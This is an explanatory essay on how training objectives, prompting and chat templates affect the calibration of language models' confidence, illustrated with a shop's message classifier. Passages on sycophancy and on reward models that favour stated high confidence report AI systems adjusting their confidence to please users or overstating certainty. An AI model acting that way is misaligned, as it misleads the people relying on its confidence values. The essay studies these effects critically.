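However, the results depended on how the question was asked. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got much worse. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and 20 worked examples didn't help. The furniture shop's "other" queue has a similar meaning, so a base model might underuse it too. Without examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 0.5, but examples improved it.

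A version of the model trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing its scores by 2.5 before applying softmax largely fixed this on three tests.

### Log loss is lowest at the true frequency

Suppose that in the training text, label A follows a certain kind of message 70% of the time and label B follows it 30% of the time. If the model gives A the probability q and B the rest, its expected log loss is

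L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7, where the loss is 0.611. The loss rises to 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.765 at 0.9 and 1.389 at 0.99. Log loss therefore penalises 0.9 and 0.99 relative to 0.7, whereas accuracy would be the same at all three because the model would choose A each time.

The same holds for a whole vocabulary. If token i follows with frequency p_i and the model gives it q_i, then

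−Σ p_i ln q_i = −Σ p_i ln p_i + Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

The first term on the right depends only on the text. The second is never negative and is zero only when every q_i equals p_i. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, and a model with the lowest possible loss would be calibrated on text like its training data.

No real model reaches that minimum, and a model that gets as close as its design allows can still be miscalibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, show this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. Every point below −1 on a line belongs to class 0, and every point above 1 belongs to class 1. Between −1 and 1, the classes are equally common, so the true probability of class 1 steps from 0 to 0.5 to 1. An S-shaped curve can't follow those steps. The curve with the lowest log loss gives about 0.7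 to some points whose true probability is 0.5, and 0.9 to others whose true probability is 1. A flat line at 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss is higher.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule of the form "replace this confidence value with that one" would reduce its expected log loss. The logistic regression fails this condition, because replacing 0.7 with 0.5 would lower its loss. The shop's model fails it too, because replacing its three confidence values with the observed shares of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 would reduce its log loss from 0.471 to 0.448.

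Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short derivation of the same connection. Take all the answers whose probability is above some threshold. Suppose the model gives them a total probability of a, but they make up a share b of the real text. Now multiply their probabilities by a factor s and rescale everything to sum to one. The expected loss changes by

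−b ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1)a)

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is a − b, which is the calibration gap. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.7, the slope is 0.1, so making s slightly smaller than 1 lowers the loss. Any model flexible enough to make this adjustment should learn it. Kalai and colleagues note that the gap is measured at only one threshold, so removing it guarantees less than a low ECE would.

### The argument from easy gains

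A large neural network can make corrections that an S-shaped curve can't. Błasiok and colleagues point out that a few extra layers could compute a simple correction, so a well-trained network has probably already learned any simple correction that would help. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a study from Apple, extends this argument from single tokens to whole answers. It groups answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer, and defines the model's confidence as the total probability of the most probable meaning. For a one-token label, this is the label's probability.

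The researchers prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when a particular kind of adjustment can't lower its loss. The adjustment raises or lowers the probability of every answer with the top meaning, by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence. They then assume that pretraining already captures any gain from such an adjustment if the model could easily learn it. Together, the proof and the assumption imply that the pretrained model is calibrated if the adjustment is easy to learn.

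That last condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the model has to adjust whole answers while generating one token at a time. Suppose a base model answers the shop's messages in full sentences. For one kind of message, it puts 80% of its probability on sentences that name delivery, but only 70% of those messages belong there. Multiplying the probability of every delivery sentence by 0.583 and rescaling would fix this:

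(0.8 × 0.583) / (0.8 × 0.583 + 0.2) = 0.70

To have this effect, the model must multiply the probability of each possible next token by

1 + (0.583 − 1) × g

and rescale. Here g is the probability that the answer will name delivery if it continues with that token. If the first token is "Delivery", g is close to 1 and the factor is 0.583. If it is "Refund", g is close to 0 and the factor is about 1. A neutral opening such as "This" might leave g at 0.8. Its factor is then 0.667, which is also the average over all tokens, so its probability stays the same after rescaling.

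The model can therefore correct its confidence only if it can predict, before writing anything, which answer it is likely to give. It doesn't need to predict the right answer. The paper proves that a small circuit can make the adjustment once it has the values of g. The proof shows that the model could represent the correction, but not that training would find it.

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, offer some support for the assumed step. They study recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running memory. They prove that if a test of limited size, applied to k tokens, gives average results that differ by α between the model's output and real text, then a somewhat larger network could lower the loss per token by at least α²/(4k). So if enlarging the network barely lowers the loss, no such test can distinguish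 the model's output from real text well.

The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible at each network size, which real training may not do. It also doesn't directly establish calibration, because a calibration test groups answers by the model's own confidence. Computing that confidence might take a test as large as the model, and the theorem doesn't cover tests that large.

The argument also concerns loss on new text, not on the training examples. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why earlier image classifiers were poorly calibrated. Developers trained those classifiers on small datasets until the classifiers fitted the training images almost perfectly, so a low training loss no longer meant a low loss on new images. Language models learn from so much text that the two losses stay close. If a shop trains an encoder with many passes over a few thousand messages,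 the encoder could have the same problem as the image classifiers, even with log loss.

### Three predictions and their tests

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* derives three predictions from the argument:

- Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, because they can usually predict their own answer.
- Post-training with reinforcement learning or DPO can break calibration, because these methods don't minimise log loss.
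- Written reasoning can break it even in a base model, because the model often can't predict its answer until it has worked through the problem.

The researchers tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from four datasets: school mathematics problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). The models answered in a few words, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after written reasoning. Every prompt contained five worked examples.

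For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers and grouped them by meaning. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the prediction as right if that group's answer was correct. They measured calibration with SmoothECE.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or in a sentence. Models with less than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probabilities models gave to lettered options, not how often a model's free-form answers agreed.

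Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The most informative comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained further on example answers, and one that also went through DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two, trained only with log loss, were better calibrated, as the argument predicts. However, this comparison covers only one family of models.

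Older evidence fits this account less well. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang et al., 2023) found that Alpaca and Vicuna were more accurate but less calibrated than LLaMA, the base model that developers trained on example instructions and conversations to make them. This training also used log loss. One possible explanation is that log loss calibrates a model for the text it is currently learning from, and a small set of conversations is very different from a classification test.

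Written reasoning made base models underconfident on both mathematics datasets. If 30 of the 50 answers to a problem are correct and the other 20 are scattered among different mistakes, the confidence is 0.6, but the most common answer is right. When this happens on most problems, accuracy is close to 100% while confidence stays far lower. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately, so mathematics wasn't the cause. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

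The researchers also tested the condition behind the predictions directly, using GSM8K and each of the three answer styles. They added a small set of trainable weights, called a LoRA adapter, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained it to predict the model's final answer from the question alone. This training required only the model's own answers, not the correct ones. The original model tended to be well calibrated where the adapter predicted its answers well.

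The badly calibrated cases were the five with written reasoning and the one in which the smallest model answered in sentences. The correlation therefore comes mainly from the contrast between written reasoning and direct answers, which also differ in other ways. But the smallest model's sentence answers are a useful exception, because they fit the proposed condition and contradict the simpler rule that only reasoning causes poor calibration.

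The study doesn't predict that every label's probability will be right. Correcting all of them would require far more complicated adjustments than correcting only the highest one, and training is less likely to find such adjustments. Even if a base model's 0.70 for delivery is reliable, its 0.26 for billing may not be.

### Text and labels unlike the training data

A base model learns how often a label follows a message in its training text, but the shop cares about how often its own staff would choose that label. If the shop sends every message that mentions a charge to billing, even when the parcel is missing, the model can't learn that rule from other people's text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* gives TruthfulQA as a case where calibration may fail for a similar reason, since common misconceptions appear often in text. The wording of the task also matters, as Kadavath and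 colleagues found large models well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the options had letters.

Calibration on the training text as a whole also doesn't guarantee calibration on a small part of it, such as support messages. If the model can recognise support messages, correcting its probabilities for them separately would lower its loss, but only slightly, because labelled support messages are probably a tiny fraction of the training text.

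Calibration learned on one task can transfer poorly to another. Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest model, with log loss, to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. After training only on TriviaQA, the model had a Brier score of 0.151 on new TriviaQA questions. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, its score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 0.5. When training also included LAMBADA and two other tasks, the LAMBADA score fell to 0.108.

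Even a perfect model couldn't be certain where the parcel message belongs. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 models on questions with this kind of uncertainty. They turned US Census records into short descriptions of people and asked yes/no questions, such as whether a person's income was above $50,000. People with the same description can have different incomes, so a calibrated model should often give probabilities well away from 0 and 1.

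The models ranked people well but were widely miscalibrated. Base models gave probabilities too close to 50%, while instruction-tuned models gave probabilities that were too extreme. Asking the instruction-tuned models to state a probability as a number improved their calibration substantially but made their ranking slightly worse.

The result for base models seems to conflict with the Apple study. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because Cruz and colleagues gave no worked examples and wrote each record as a list of facts, a format probably rare in training text. Trivia questions also have a single correct answer, so calibration on them only requires the model's confidence to reflect gaps in what it has learned. The census test is the closer comparison for a shop with many ambiguous messages.

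Worked examples can change calibration greatly, sometimes for the worse. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in LLaMA 30B. AG News and SST-2 are the news and film-review datasets described earlier. In RTE and CB, the task is to decide whether one statement follows from another.

| Dataset | Accuracy with 0, 1 and 8 examples | ECE with 0, 1, 4 and 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 37%, 83%, 86% | 0.261, 0.043, 0.049, 0.047 |
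| SST-2 | 61%, 93%, 96% | 0.083, 0.163, 0.112, 0.080 |
| RTE | 67%, 74%, 75% | 0.023, 0.051, 0.048, 0.058 |
| CB | 50%, 70%, 80% | 0.069, 0.312, 0.192, 0.181 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that calibration first worsens and then improves as examples are added. SST-2 follows that pattern, but on AG News the first example reduced calibration error by more than 80%. On RTE the error never returned to its starting level, and on CB it was still more than twice as high with eight examples as with none. The low starting error on CB is also unimpressive, since the model was right only half the time.

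With one example, only 7% of the SST-2 answers were wrong, too few for overconfidence to explain most of the 0.163 calibration error. The example apparently raised the model's accuracy more than its confidence.

Accuracy and calibration also depend on which examples are in the prompt. With eight different examples, the smaller LLaMA 7B reached 95% accuracy on SST-2 with an ECE of 0.064. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a single example instead, accuracy fell to 82% or 61%, depending on how they repeated it, and ECE rose to 0.111 or 0.219. The shop therefore needs to measure calibration again whenever it changes the examples in its prompt, even if the model and the four labels stay the same.

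## What preference and reward training do to the probabilities

Base models that answer directly are mostly well calibrated, but many of the chat models built from them are overconfident. Part of the reason is that the training objectives differ. Base models are trained to minimize log loss, which is lowest when a model gives each label a probability equal to its true frequency. A reward for right answers is highest when the model always gives the label that is most often right, even if that label is often wrong.

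### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compares the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. OpenAI checked the probability the model gave each answer letter, A to D, against how often that answer was right. The ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after.

The second figure averages over all four options, which makes it look small. Suppose a model gets 86% of the questions right, GPT-4's published score on MMLU, and always gives its chosen option a probability of 1. Its ECE would be 0.14 for the chosen options alone but only 0.07 for all four, because the three rejected options have a probability of 0 and are usually wrong. The post-trained GPT-4's ECE is therefore about what near-total certainty would produce.

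Post-training changed the probabilities much more than the answers. OpenAI found that the base and post-trained models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a set of human exams. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so we can't tell from it how much of the damage to calibration came from RLHF and how much from any other training on example answers.

The damage may also differ between tests. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tests GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Where GPT-4's answers had an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. If this was the post-trained GPT-4, it was still quite well calibrated on that exam.

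### Why a reward sharpens the probabilities

RLHF and reinforcement learning on checkable answers both train a model to earn a high average reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the model doesn't lose its other abilities. Suppose the starting model gives label i the probability p_i, the trained model gives it q_i, and the label earns an average reward of r_i. Training then tries to maximise

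Σ q_i r_i − β Σ q_i ln(q_i / p_i)

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the probabilities have drifted, and it is zero if they haven't changed. β controls how strongly drift is penalized, so a small β allows large changes.

To find the best probabilities, define

q*_i = p_i exp(r_i / β) / Z, with Z = Σ_j p_j exp(r_j / β)

Taking logarithms gives ln p_i = ln q*_i − r_i / β + ln Z. When we substitute this into the objective, the reward terms cancel and leave

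β ln Z − β Σ q_i ln(q_i / q*_i)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The sum in the second term is never negative and is zero only when every q_i equals q*_i. The optimal model therefore multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

This is the same operation as the correction that multiplied the probability of every delivery sentence by 0.583. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* calls it exponential tilting. The factor in that correction came from the gap between confidence and accuracy, whereas in reward training it comes from the reward, which here does not depend on calibration.

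Now suppose that for some kind of message, label A is right 70% of the time and label B 30%, and the model can't tell the two cases apart. It starts out calibrated, with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. A right label earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With β = 0.1, the odds of A become

(0.70 / 0.30) × exp((0.7 − 0.3) / 0.1) = 2.33 × 54.6 ≈ 127 to 1

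The probability of A rises to 0.992, but A is still right only 70% of the time. Other values of β give the following results:

| β | Probability of A | ECE | Share right if the software always takes the top label | Share right if it draws labels at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.700 | 0 | 70% | 58% |
| 1 | 0.777 | 0.077 | 70% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.839 | 0.139 | 70% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 0.945 | 0.245 | 70% | 68% |
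| 0.1 | 0.992 | 0.292 | 70% | 70% |

The last column shows how this improves accuracy during training. In reinforcement learning, the software draws answers at random according to the model's probabilities. The calibrated model picks A 70% of the time and B 30%, so it is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. Moving probability to A raises this share towards 70%. A shop that always takes the most probable label was already right 70% of the time, so the change leaves its accuracy the same but removes a useful confidence value.

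Suppose the original probabilities for the parcel message, 0.70 for delivery and 0.26 for billing, were correct. With β = 0.1, they would become 0.995 and 0.005. The furniture shop would then accept the delivery label without checking it, and its staff would no longer see billing as a serious alternative.

The harm is limited to cases that the model can't distinguish. If the model could tell from a message's wording whether A or B was right, it could learn to give the right label a probability close to 1 each time, and that confidence would be justified.

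In this simple setting, sharpening also keeps the confidence values in the same order. With two labels and β = 0.1, a label that is right 60% of the time gets a probability of 0.917, one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.992, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 0.99996. AUROC would therefore stay the same while calibration became much worse. Dividing the underlying scores by about 5.5 would return the probabilities to roughly 0.61, 0.71 and 0.86. This may be why Kadavath and colleagues could largely fix their RLHF model's calibration by dividing its scores by 2.5.

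The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion and could set every probability freely. Real training stops earlier, limits the size of each update, and uses one network for all inputs. The derivation therefore shows which way training pushes the probabilities, but not how far they have moved in a particular chat model.

### When the reward comes from preferences

In RLHF, the reward usually comes from a model that developers fit to comparisons between pairs of answers. The usual assumption is that people prefer A to B with probability

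1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If 70% of people prefer A, the two rewards differ by ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. Putting this difference into the optimum gives

odds of A after training = odds before × (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β)

If A and B start equally probable and β is 1, A ends with a probability of 0.70, the same as the share of people who prefer it. If β is 0.1, the odds in favor of A become about 4,800 to 1. DPO has the same optimum because it is derived from the same objective, but it doesn't train a separate reward model.

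Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call results like this "preference collapse" in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, meaning that the model gives an answer a higher probability than the share of people who prefer it. They propose that the collapse also spreads to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

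In one test, four open-weight models answered questions from three multiple-choice datasets. They were right on 43% to 63% of the questions and had ECEs of 0.142 to 0.201. These figures show overconfidence but don't identify its cause. The formula implies that preferences between whole replies collapse when β is small, but the idea that this collapse spreads to single letters is a hypothesis. A direct test would vary how strongly preferences collapse and measure whether calibration on the letters changes too.

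The choice of models also weakens Xiao and colleagues' claim that poor calibration is universal among preference-trained models. They picked these four models partly because they were badly calibrated, and in their own tests the official version of Llama 3.1 8B had decent calibration. They also list Vicuna 7B as a product of RLHF, but its developers trained it on example conversations with log loss, so preference collapse can't explain its ECE of 0.142.

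### Reward models that favour high stated confidence

RLHF could also affect the confidence that a model writes out. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers that state more confidence. They took about 3,000 pairs of answers, each with a better and a worse answer, from a standard test for reward models. To each answer they added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3).

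Two of the tests compared two copies of the same answer, one with a high score and one with a low score. Another gave the worse answer of each pair a high score and the better answer a low one. Tulu 2 is a DPO model, which can serve as a reward model because DPO training implicitly assigns a reward to each answer.

| Reward model | High confidence wins on the same better answer | High confidence wins on the same worse answer | Worse answer wins with no scores | Worse answer wins with high confidence against low |
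|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM Llama 3 8B | 97% | 87% | 8% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 97% | 94% | 17% | 52% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 60% | 59% | 25% | 36% |

A preference for high confidence makes sense only on the better answers. A single line of text made ArmoRM score the worse answer higher most of the time. The bias was much weaker in the DPO model.

It's less clear how much this bias affects models trained with such rewards. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration compared with the models they started from, but the ECE of the stated confidence rose in 11 of their 24 comparisons and fell in 13. The comparisons cover two models, six datasets and two ways of prompting. AUROC fell in 15, mostly by small amounts. When Llama 3 8B reasoned through school mathematics problems, its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257 because its accuracy rose from 55% to 74% while its stated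 confidence stayed close to 100%.

A second version of the training gives a more direct test because some of its prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model scored answers that contained one. For an overconfident model, accuracy plus ECE equals the average confidence. On TruthfulQA without written reasoning, this sum was about 0.87 for Llama before RLHF, 0.89 after ordinary RLHF and 0.99 after the version with confidence scores. On the mathematics problems, also without reasoning, the sum was exactly 1 and the AUROC was 0.5, so Llama must have stated full confidence every time.

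Leng and colleagues ran the same training with a reward model adjusted to penalise high confidence on worse answers, and ECE was lower in all 24 comparisons. This is good evidence that bias in a reward model can make a language model overstate its confidence. The effect seems small if the training prompts rarely ask for confidence. The experiment doesn't measure label probabilities, so it can't explain why those become too extreme.

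Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest sycophancy as another possible cause. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so RLHF can teach a model to adjust its confidence to the user's beliefs. This could matter to the furniture shop, whose customers often say what they think has gone wrong. A message that starts "I'm sure this is a billing error" might raise the probability of billing more than it should. But showing that a model agrees with users too often doesn't establish how much this adds to its calibration error.

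### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that reinforcement learning on checkable answers conflicts directly with calibration once a model is overconfident.

The earlier example shows why. If the model gives A probability q, an answer sampled from it is right with probability 0.3 + 0.4q, so raising q always increases the expected reward. But calibration is best at q = 0.70, and raising q further makes it worse. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this for overconfident models whose more confident answers are more often right.

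They also state that, without a term that rewards variety, any optimal model puts all its probability on a single response. This is too strong, because a model that divides its probability between two correct solutions also earns the full reward. The statement holds for a classifier when each message has exactly one right label, but in that case putting a probability of 1 on the right label isn't a problem. Overconfidence arises when the model can't distinguish between messages that have different right labels.

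Their experiment used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Ma and colleagues applied it to Qwen3 8B, a model that had already gone through post-training, using mathematics problems. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. The confidence values also became more alike. The averages over five mathematics tests were:

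| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| Positive calibration error | 0.312 | 0.362 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that GRPO makes overconfidence worse, even though ECE fell on all five tests. They note that ECE can fall just because accuracy rises, so they rely instead on "positive calibration error", which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. By their definition, this is one part of ECE, so it cannot exceed ECE. But the positive calibration error of 0.362 is much larger than the ECE of 0.248, so they must have calculated it differently, and its rise is hard to interpret.

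On the AIME problems, accuracy rose by 15 percentage points, from 27.5% to 42.5%. Confidence rose by about ten points, so the average gap between them narrowed.

The effect on discrimination was mixed. Average AUROC fell on mathematics, but when Ma and colleagues trained the model on programming instead, AUROC rose on all three tests, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788. All these results support the claim that reinforcement learning raises confidence, but they are weaker evidence about a classifier that answers with one token, because they concern confidence in long written solutions.

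### One model trained in three ways

Xie and colleagues ran an experiment that is closer to the furniture shop's problem. They took Qwen3 4B Instruct and trained three copies of it for 1,600 steps each, using the same 35,000 examples from their set of tasks. The copies differed only in the method:

- Supervised tuning used log loss on the right answers. For mathematics and trivia questions, these were correct answers that the model itself had written, which kept its style the same.
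- GRPO gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a drift penalty of β = 0.001.
- DPO trained the model to favour the right label over a randomly chosen wrong one, with β = 0.05. For mathematics and trivia, the rejected answer was simply blank.

With β = 0.001, the odds in the earlier example would be multiplied by exp(400), so the penalty would do almost nothing to prevent sharpening. GRPO rescales its rewards, which changes the exact figure but not this conclusion.

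Xie and colleagues then measured confidence on seven tests. They used label probabilities for the four classification tests and P(True) for the mathematics test and the two trivia tests. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

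Supervised tuning gave the best-calibrated confidence values. On the four classification tests, the tuned model's ECE was between 0.013 and 0.040, compared with 0.132 to 0.196 for the starting model.

Xie and colleagues found that GRPO reduced ECE from 0.163 to 0.135 and left AUROC almost unchanged. DPO reduced ECE further but also lowered AUROC, so the model's confidence became somewhat worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their abstract says that both methods degraded the reliability of confidence, but these results don't support that for GRPO.

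GRPO's average AUROC combines a drop on classification tests with a rise on tests that used P(True). On the four classification tests, the average fell from 0.795 to 0.778, with the largest drop on AG News, from 0.750 to 0.700. On the three P(True) tests, it rose from 0.822 to 0.851.

Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, and the AG News results fit this explanation. GRPO made the probabilities on AG News slightly more extreme, raising average confidence from 0.988 to 0.997, but accuracy rose more, from 85.6% to 88.8%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed.

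This explanation doesn't hold for trivia questions that the model answered from memory. GRPO left accuracy at 54%, yet ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by P(True) and divided them into ten equal groups. The table shows the average P(True) for each of the middle groups, followed by the share of right answers.

| Group, from least to most confident | Starting model | GRPO | Supervised tuning |
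|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.234, 24% | 0.000, 17% | 0.228, 15% |
| Fourth | 0.977, 34% | 0.000, 30% | 0.312, 23% |
| Fifth | 1.000, 45% | 0.011, 44% | 0.457, 44% |
| Sixth | 1.000, 59% | 0.959, 67% | 0.644, 64% |
| Seventh | 1.000, 74% | 1.000, 79% | 0.784, 81% |

After GRPO, P(True) jumped from about 0 in the group with 44% right answers to about 1 in the group with 67%, as the reward formula predicts. The training data included questions about whether an answer was correct, with a reward for the right "yes" or "no". If a certain kind of answer is right less than half the time, "no" earns more reward than "yes", so P(True) moves towards 0, and above half it moves towards 1.

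The starting model made the same kind of jump too early, between 24% and 34%. GRPO moved the jump to the right place, which reduced ECE, but only supervised tuning produced the gradual increase of a calibrated model. After supervised tuning, P(True) for the fifth group was 0.457, and 44% of those answers were right.

The table also shows that reward training can cause underconfidence. After GRPO, P(True) for the fourth group was 0.000, although 30% of those answers were right. A two-label classifier that reports the confidence of its chosen label can't report a confidence this low, because a very low probability for one label means a very high one for the other.

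The starting model's label probabilities still contained useful information, even where they looked identical. On AG News, nine of the ten groups had an average confidence of 1.000 to three decimal places, but accuracy rose from 72% in the least confident of these to 96% in the most confident. The differences in confidence lay beyond the third decimal, as in the example where 70% and 90% became 0.992 and 0.99996. An interface that rounds its probabilities to two decimals would remove these differences.

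Qwen3's developers had already used GRPO as the last step of their own training, so the model Xie and colleagues started with had probably already been sharpened. This limits the experiment's main claim. The results show that supervised tuning can undo much of the miscalibration and that more GRPO or DPO doesn't, but they don't show that GRPO makes a calibrated model overconfident. Xie and colleagues could have tested that by applying GRPO to the copy with an ECE of 0.034.

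The supervised tuning examples came from the same tasks as the test questions, so training with log loss could calibrate the model for exactly those tasks. Its probabilities might be less reliable on a shop's support messages if its training hadn't included any.

### How strong each explanation is

A model can still have well-calibrated label probabilities after reward training. Xie and colleagues also tested GLM-4 9B, another post-trained model, without further training. Its ECE was 0.016, 0.025 and 0.037 on three of the classification tests and 0.086 on AG News, while Gemma 3 4B had ECEs of 0.154 to 0.357 on the same four tests. GLM-4 was less reliable with P(True), where its ECE ranged from 0.137 to 0.315, so good label probabilities don't guarantee that a model can estimate whether its own answers are correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also leaves open the possibility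 that a model stays calibrated after reinforcement learning.

Instruction tuning can also worsen calibration. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured LLaMA 7B's calibration on ordinary text, names in Wikipedia articles and MMLU as the model went through instruction tuning and then RLHF. Instruction tuning generally worsened calibration, more so with more passes over the data. RLHF caused no significant further decline.

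Instruction tuning uses log loss, so the damage to calibration again probably occurred because the example answers were very different from the tests. Zhu and colleagues found more damage from Alpaca, a set of fairly uniform answers generated by another model, than from an equally large set of conversations written by volunteers. They suggest that the volunteers' conversations did less damage because they were more varied.

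Their finding about RLHF is weaker evidence because they trained only a small set of added weights during that stage, and their instruction-tuning tests showed that this method limits damage to calibration. The model had also lost some calibration before RLHF began. A longer run that updated all the weights might have had a larger effect.

The sharpening effect of a reward is the best-supported explanation for extreme label probabilities. It follows from the training objective, and the jump in P(True) near 50% is hard to explain without it. The comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, in which only the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, also supports this explanation. It is not known how much of a particular chat model's overconfidence comes from this effect, because developers rarely publish the penalty they used or test calibration after each training stage.

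It is also well established that reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, but this applies to what a model writes about its confidence. It is plausible that preference collapse spreads to multiple-choice letters and that sycophancy affects calibration, but both are largely untested. For the furniture shop, the contrast between GLM-4 and Gemma 3 matters more than the exact mix of causes, because it shows that the shop can't tell from post-training alone whether a model that gives a probability of 0.90 is right 90% of the time. The shop has to check the model against messages that its staff have labelled.

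## Chat format, written reasoning and grading that rewards guessing

Prompting, as well as training, can affect a chat model's confidence. If the furniture shop puts each message in a chat format or asks for an explanation before the label, the model's confidence can become less reliable, even though its weights stay the same. Another possible cause is the way developers grade models, because most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

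### The chat template

A chat template adds markers that show which parts of a text the user wrote and which parts the model wrote. Researchers normally test base models without a template and chat models with one, so a difference in calibration could come from the training or the template. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the two effects by testing six open-weight models on MMLU, each in three versions. They read the probabilities of the answer letters A to D. The table gives the ECE.

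| Model | Base model | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points, and the template added another 2.7. The template made almost no difference to Qwen3 4B but caused about half of the total increase in the two Llama models. Accuracy also rose at both steps.

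Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that their ECE covers all four options, but their figures look more like errors for the chosen answer alone. With the template, Gemma 3 4B got 42% of the questions wrong. If it had been certain of every answer, its ECE over all four options would have been about 0.21, half the reported 0.421. The two kinds of ECE can't be compared, so it's safer not to compare these figures with those from other studies. The three versions of each model are still comparable with one another.

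The experiment treats post-training as a single step. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) looked at separate stages in four families of small open models whose developers published a copy after each stage. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between average confidence and accuracy was 9.3 points larger after preference training than after supervised tuning. This is what the sharpening effect predicts, although two of the four families share nearly the same training recipe.

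### Confidence in the model's own answers

The chat format also matters when a model checks an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with one proposed answer and measured their confidence in it using P(True), a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high". The answer appeared either in the model's own turn or in the user's. They tested all four options this way, so the answer in the model's turn was often one it would not have chosen.

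Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own than when the user supplied it, by 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. Because only one of the four options is right, the four confidence values should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answers and 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 7.6 to 22.2 points.

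Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making a model more confident in the user's answer. The researchers suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that it was confident in that answer. The percentage prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer"), which could explain part of that difference.

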